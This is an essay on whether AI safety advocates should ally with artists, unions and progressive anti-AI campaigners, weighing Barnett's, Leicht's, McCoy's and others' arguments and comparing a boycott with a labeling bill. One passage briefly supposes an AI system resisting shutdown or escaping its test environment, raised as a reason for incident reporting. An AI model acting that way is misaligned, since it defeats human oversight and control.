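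But partisanship in elections doesn't always carry over into lawmaking. Matt Grossmann and Casey Dominguez found that interest groups line up with one party or the other when they endorse candidates and give money, but build much more mixed coalitions around bills. *Interest Groups and Strange Bedfellows* (The Monkey Cage, 2009) explains that different groups can want the same policy for different reasons. The moratorium vote followed that pattern, and Blackburn's appearance alongside Sanders on the Assembly's program suggests that the pattern still held after another year of campaigning.

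Repeated partnerships may change what legislators think a cause is about. *Power in a Union*, a study of how unexpected partnerships form, argues that such partnerships reshape which groups and ideas seem to "fit together" politically. AI safety may come to look like ordinary public protection if churches, parents and engineers keep appearing beside its advocates. But if the most visible partners are unions and progressive super PACs, Republicans may come to see it as another part of the Democrats' economic program, which would give them a reason to oppose even a testing bill that costs employers nothing.

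The White House had rejected the safety camp's demands before most of these ties existed, so the alliance has probably done little harm there so far. It could do more if Trump changes advisers and looks for a law he can present as his own. Some Republicans already have an argument for supporting one in *Republicans can help America win the AI race safely*, which Transformer published as a companion to Trahan's essay. A senator who accepts that argument could vote for compulsory testing as a way to stay ahead of China, but would find it much harder to vote for the same bill if it were presented as a victory over Silicon Valley.

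## On what terms could safety advocates ally with the backlash?

An alliance with artists or unions can mean anything from opposing the same bill to adopting each other's demands, and safety advocates have argued since 2022 about how far to go. They disagree about the risk to their reputation, whether the allies' policies would make AI safer, and who would control a joint movement.

### Barnett's case against borrowing artists' policies

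In December 2022, artists staged a mass protest against AI art on the portfolio site ArtStation. Some people were reportedly organizing to hire a lobbyist to push for stricter copyright law. A few of Matthew Barnett's friends thought safety advocates should side with the artists just to slow AI down. Barnett (2022) explained why he disagreed in a LessWrong post, *Slightly against aligning with neo-luddites*.

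He had no great objection to an advocate who says, "I agree with delaying AI, but not for that reason." He worried that advocates would go further and help pass the artists' own policies, on the theory that any delay is better than none.

That theory treats AI progress as a single thing that a law can slow. Barnett replied that progress depends on several inputs, mainly computing power, data and algorithms. A copyright law would restrict only the data. Companies could keep buying chips and inventing better methods, and if Congress later relaxed the law, they could apply those improvements to the newly available data all at once. Researchers call this stored-up potential an "overhang". It is dangerous because a sudden jump in ability leaves people less time to notice and fix problems.

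Barnett's main objection was that limits on AI's inputs also affect what kind of AI companies build. A system built with few chips and plentiful data would differ from one built with many chips and little data, and one of them may be easier to align, meaning to get it to pursue what people intend. He argued that advocates should therefore choose limits that favor the safer kind. Artists choose limits for other reasons, so their choice would match the advocates' only by luck. He imagined Congress restricting commercial training to works in the public domain. Talking to the resulting model might feel like talking to someone from more than 95 years ago, and safety researchers might lose access to data they needed. Quintin Pope replied under the post that language models learn human values mainly by imitating people, so excluding most people's writing could make them worse at learning those values.

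Finally, a poor rule can be hard to replace, so an advocate who backs one because it is better than nothing may lose the chance to pass a good one later.

### What Casper, Sevilla and Manheim answered

Stephen Casper, an AI safety researcher, thought Barnett was attacking a position nobody held, since advocates can work with artists for a particular purpose without adopting their whole agenda. He also expected strict copyright law to slow dangerous work by making image generators harder to develop, depriving AI companies of revenue, and setting precedents that might later apply to other kinds of AI. He argued that even a rule that hindered safety research could be worthwhile if it hindered risky research more, and he asked for a concrete story in which safety researchers would fare worse.

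A large AI company can pay for a licensed archive, but a university lab that studies how models go wrong may not be able to. That is a reason for safety advocates to ask for a research exemption rather than oppose a licensing law altogether.

Jaime Sevilla, a co-founder of the research group Epoch AI, wanted to judge each policy separately. He expected the artists' movement to support laws denying copyright to AI-generated images, limiting training to data whose owners had opted in, and requiring labels on AI-generated content. He called labels "slightly good for AI safety" and was undecided about the other two. He doubted that copyright law would obstruct safety research, because the most useful data, such as people's scores for a model's answers, was unlikely to be public anyway. But he also thought better enforcement could backfire by creating a market for large, carefully chosen datasets.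 Hardly anyone was trying to sell such data, because enforcing copyright in it was a "nightmare".

So the same law might slow AI down if Casper's reasoning is right, or speed it up if Sevilla's is. That supports Barnett's claim that artists' policies would reduce the danger only by accident. His example of the antique chatbot is weaker because, as one commenter who was happy to be called a Luddite pointed out, artists were asking for consent or payment, not a total ban on copyrighted data.

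David Manheim, a policy researcher, complained that the post encouraged people to condemn "collaboration with the enemy" without saying when collaboration does harm. Real decisions are about particular bills, and even "block progress on data" is too vague a description to judge one by. Barnett admitted he had been somewhat vague. His one example of something he would not endorse was funding the artists' lobbying group, and he said he wasn't asking anyone to refuse to work with people he might call neo-Luddites. Manheim agreed about the funding. Their remaining disagreement was fairly small, since both wanted advocates to examine a policy before supporting it.

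### The exception for very short timelines

Barnett's one exception was if very powerful AI was less than five years away. Helping "vaguely friendly groups" pass badly designed rules would then be "desperate, but sensible", though he was a little more optimistic about how much time was left.

Five years after Barnett's post is December 2027. Transformer's *AI populism's safety problem*, from April 2026, reports a forecast by Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the researchers behind the scenario *AI 2027*. He gave mid-2028 as his median date for when an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software. That milestone would probably come shortly before "very powerful AI". If the forecast is right, Barnett was narrowly correct to think the situation in 2022 wasn't yet desperate. But by December 2026, mid-2028 is only about a year and a half away, so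 anyone who accepts the forecast and uses Barnett's test today would conclude that the exception applies.

But Barnett excused bad rules only because, with so little time, "there might not be much else we can do". With more time, he expected chances to regulate AI explicitly to prevent extinction, and those chances have come. By late 2026 senators were openly discussing the danger, and California had enacted the safety law SB 53. Short timelines are now a reason to push harder for laws like SB 53, and a much weaker reason to back a copyright law to delay AI.

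### Who would steer a joint movement?

Leicht, who warned that popular campaigning could make safety experts lose credibility, also expected a broad safety movement to lose focus on its purpose. This is movement capture, in which members or causes with aims other than the founders' take over a movement.

He thinks people commit to a movement's vague ideas and specific demands, and judge its success by those demands. Safety advocates have to keep changing theirs because the technology keeps changing. A movement built around a pause at the level of GPT-4, a 2023 model, would by now be asking for something unworkable. Yet members often see such changes as a betrayal. Road safety campaigners could move from seat belts to car design to speed limits because everyone could count the deaths. Nobody can observe a fall in the chance of extinction, so leaders of a safety movement would have trouble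 justifying a new direction. Anger at corporations and fears about inequality or the environment are easier to campaign on, and would gradually take over.

Leicht instead proposes a mix of narrow groups, each speaking for one constituency. His model is Encode, which combined its identity as a youth group with legislation on child sexual abuse material. Artists could do the same with copyright. Such a group is harder to capture, and if it embarrasses itself, few people will blame safety researchers. But a group devoted to artists' copyright has no particular reason to help with superintelligence. Narrow groups can also join broad alliances, as Encode did when it signed the Pro-Human AI Declaration.

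In March 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez introduced a bill to ban the construction of data centers until Congress passed laws to make AI safe, share its economic gains and keep it from raising electricity prices. Leicht's *Press Play To Continue* argues that safety advocates would be among the weakest members of any coalition able to pass such a bill. Nearly every other interest in the coalition has a bigger lobby, so safety advocates would lose disputes over details. They might get a pause without the export controls, for example. Leicht thinks a partial pause would be worse than none, because chips, money and talent would move abroad, possibly to a country that isn't a democracy. He argues that a safe pause needs an enforceable treaty, and that politicians facing an election would take the easy domestic win and put off the treaty.

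The bill included export controls, though Transformer noted that it offered no route to a treaty. Transformer also called safety concerns "a very junior partner" in the anti-AI coalition. Sanders talked about extinction at length when he announced the bill. Ocasio-Cortez used "existential" to describe electricity costs, deepfakes and immigration enforcement.

*Contra Leicht on AI pauses*, a reply on LessWrong, argues that advocates should join anyway and help steer the anti-AI movement, since it is happening whether Leicht likes it or not. It also doubts that advocates could have enough power to popularize a pause but too little to shape it. Leicht answered that he expected the movement too but found this combination quite plausible, because spreading a slogan takes much less power than persuading politicians to accept a costly treaty.

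Leicht has the stronger argument where laws are concerned. The Declaration is some evidence against it, since the Future of Life Institute brought in much larger unions and still got a document built around its own concerns. But a union gives up very little by signing a list of principles, and it would bargain much harder over a bill that affected its members' jobs.

Alex McCoy, who led the left wing of Humans First until it split, thinks safety advocates risk more by staying out of the backlash than by joining it. He told Transformer that persuasion alone will never match the industry's money and influence, so advocates need allies "who can lend their power". Left-wing organizers try to center campaigns on the people a problem hurts most, because those people will fight hardest. McCoy calls jobs, surveillance, children's safety and data centers the "symptoms". He sees the disease as a group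 of billionaire investors and executives who answer to nobody, and he thinks people who warn of extinction are describing the same disease from another angle.

His diagnosis fits the risk of concentrated power better than the risk of losing control of AI. Executives who had to answer to the public might take fewer risks, but their engineers still wouldn't know how to control a superhuman system. People who joined the movement to rein in billionaires might be satisfied and leave before anyone had solved that problem.

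John Sherman, who was briefly the Center for AI Safety's spokesman, now runs a nonprofit called GuardRail Now. He thinks "we have to take side roads to get to the destination", which for him is preventing extinction. He wants advocates to seek out parents who worry about their children and towns that worry about data centers. He is more interested in convincing people that they can make a difference than that superintelligence is bad.

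Each of the four describes a different failure. Barnett worries about a copyright law that does nothing for safety and is very hard to repeal. Leicht worries about a movement that wins victories without reducing the danger, or a pause in one country that increases it. McCoy fears that Congress will write an AI law with whoever shows up and leave out the safety camp's concerns. Sherman thinks the field is already failing because it won't take indirect routes, which leaves it "stuck."

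Leicht and McCoy fear nearly the same law, one that regulates AI but does little about catastrophe. Leicht thinks safety advocates could end up with such a law if they join a coalition too large to steer, while McCoy thinks they could if they stay out of it.

Which of them is right may depend on whether the coalition wants to stop a law or write one. Leicht, in *Seductive Salience*, grants that broad coalitions are good at blocking things. The one that defeated the federal moratorium on state AI laws included everyone from "artists in Nashville to doomers on War Room", and they only needed to share a dislike of the moratorium. Once the task was to draft rules, they had little to agree on. Amba Kak says much the same in AI Now Institute's *Why the AI Moratorium’s Defeat May Signal a New Political Era*: "It's easy for all of us to agree on what we don't want." For laws that need precision,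 Leicht suggests quieter cooperation. Advocates could work out in advance what a democratic socialist might sensibly propose about AI and workers, and get those ideas to politicians like Sanders before they go looking for a policy.

### Safeguards and their weaknesses

The most common safeguard is to keep organizations separate. PauseAI held its February 2026 London march jointly with Pull the Plug, a new group founded by former film story editor Harry Atkinson and Extinction Rebellion co-founder Frieda Lurken. Pull the Plug wants citizens' assemblies with legal power to decide how companies develop AI, while PauseAI had its own demand. *One year of PauseAI UK* reports that the two groups turned out in equal numbers and calls the march a great success of coalition building.

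A bystander would have had trouble telling the groups apart. Transformer's *‘Scream if you want to move slower!’* describes an illustrator's flag that read "AI is the thief of everything", chants about jobs, data and children, and a speech on corporate power that barely mentioned AI. Legal separation didn't protect Humans First either, because critics could easily look up who had founded it.

A statement on one issue lets people sign without endorsing each other's other views. PauseAI's demand at the march was limited to one issue. PauseAI UK's event page, *PauseAI x Pull the Plug*, asked the head of every AI company to support a pause "in principle", on condition that every other company and country paused too and independent auditors checked. PauseAI (2026) described this as a first step toward binding international regulation. The demand is weak because a chief executive could agree while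 giving up almost nothing, confident that the condition would never be met. Transformer also doubted that such a hedged demand could rally many people.

Disclosing funding preempts the charge of hiding it. In its article on Humans First, Transformer disclosed that its main funder is Coefficient Giving, the grant-maker at the center of the accusations. Readers can then decide how far to trust the coverage, but disclosure doesn't remove the conflict of interest, and it alerts hostile readers to it. Hiding funding is riskier. Transformer reported that some child safety groups quit the Parents & Kids Safe AI Coalition once they realized that OpenAI was paying for it.

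Groups can also set rules for their members. PauseAI's American branch welcomes people with any worry about AI as long as they agree with its proposed solutions, an organizer told Transformer. Requiring agreement is a sensible defense against capture by people with other goals, though it would exclude an illustrator who wants payment for training data but doesn't want a pause. PauseAI also bans lawbreaking, but the ban binds only people who stay in the group, and Stop AI's founders left.

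Allies can disagree in public. "We do not agree on everything," PauseAI's chief executive, Maxime Fournes, told the London marchers. That was honest but too general to protect anyone's reputation, since an engineer in the crowd still wouldn't know whether PauseAI considers AI art theft. More specific disagreement is clearer but can strain an alliance. Faiz Shakir, an adviser to Sanders, accused established safety groups of "coziness around AI development", which is unlikely to encourage cooperation. Leaving a disagreement unstated can also draw criticism. Spitfire News criticized a Humans First organizer for praising Senator Marsha Blackburn's national AI framework, because its reporter believes Blackburn supports a separate bill, the Kids Online Safety Act, partly to limit what children can read about LGBTQ people. The organizer could have praised the framework while explicitly rejecting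 that aim.

Finally, many campaigners call themselves "pro-human" to avoid being called "anti-AI". The term appears in the names of the Declaration, the coalition and the September assembly in Washington, and it lets a church or union join without declaring itself against a technology its members use. But campaigners can't make journalists adopt it. The headline of a report on the assembly, *Hit the brakes* (Stan, 2026), emphasized stopping. A Transformer article called PauseAI an "anti-AI activist group", and a reader had to point out that PauseAI rejects that description. The term "pro-human" also implies that opponents are against humans, which may annoy the engineers it is supposed to reassure. And the Pro-Human AI Coalition's website advertises "messaging proven to move people from concern to action", which is very close to what Andrew Ng accuses the movement of doing.

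### A boycott and a labeling law compared

Suppose a safety group and an illustrators' association are choosing a joint campaign. They could ask the public to boycott AI art, or they could support a bill that would require labels on AI-generated pictures, voices and video, and make the largest AI developers publish safety tests and report serious incidents. The bill is hypothetical, but the Declaration calls for labels, and California's SB 53 already requires incident reports.

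| Question | Boycott of AI art | Labeling and transparency bill |
|---|---|---|
| Do the advocates believe the claim? | Some do; many don't or use AI every day | Most probably do |
| Does it reduce severe risk? | Hardly | Labels slightly; incident reports more |
| Who would hear it? | Artists, their audiences and engineers | Mainly legislators, their staff and companies |
| How easily could they withdraw? | At any time, but artists would feel deserted | Easily before the vote, with difficulty afterward |

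The boycott's first problem is that people who fear AI disagree about whether making pictures with it wrongs anyone, as the effective altruists' debate about AI art showed. An advocate can support labels without taking a side in that debate, as long as they think people should know when a machine made what they are looking at.

The boycott would also do very little about severe risk. By Casper's reasoning, it might deprive AI companies of some revenue, but they have many other products to sell. Labels help against deepfakes and impersonation, but they wouldn't stop a system that resisted shutdown. Incident reports are more useful because officials could learn in time to act that a model had escaped its test environment. Leicht's program starts with transparency and safety reporting, so even he might support that part of the bill. *Contra Leicht on AI pauses* argues that such measures are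 clearly inadequate, and asks what happens if the reports show that a system is too dangerous. The bill gives no answer, so an advocate who shares that view would have to treat the bill as a first step.

The boycott's main advantage over the bill is that more people would hear about it. It needs no legislature, and an illustrator can explain it in one post. But engineers would hear about it too, and many would see it as hostile to the tools they use at work. Few people outside politics would notice the bill, so it would bring in fewer recruits.

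A boycott has no legal force and no natural end. The safety group could drop out at any time, but the illustrators would remember that it had. With the bill, the group could announce at the start that it would withdraw if legislators removed the incident reports and kept only the labels. Leicht expects a junior partner to lose that kind of trade. After the vote, Barnett's worry about lock-in applies. An expiry date would help by forcing legislators to reconsider the bill.

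A rough calculation shows how a group might weigh recruits against lost trust. All the figures are invented. Suppose the boycott brings the safety group 20,000 new supporters but costs it the trust of 50 engineers and congressional aides. The bill brings 5,000 supporters and costs it the trust of five. The group thinks losing one engineer or aide does as much harm as gaining 40 people who call their legislators about severe risk does good. To break even, it needs this share of its new supporters to call:

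break-even share = (engineers and aides lost × 40) ÷ new supporters

The boycott breaks even if 10 percent of new supporters call (2,000 ÷ 20,000), and the bill breaks even if 4 percent do (200 ÷ 5,000). If 6 percent call in either case, the boycott produces 1,200 callers and a loss worth 2,000, which leaves the group 800 behind. The bill produces 300 callers and a loss worth 200, which leaves the group 100 ahead.

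The result depends heavily on the figure of 40. At 20, the two campaigns tie, each with a net gain of 200, and at anything lower the boycott does better. A group that organizes marches could reasonably choose a lower figure than one that briefs officials, so the same boycott might help PauseAI and harm a research institute. The calculation leaves out the bill's effect on safety if it passed, and it assumes that the alliance caused every loss.
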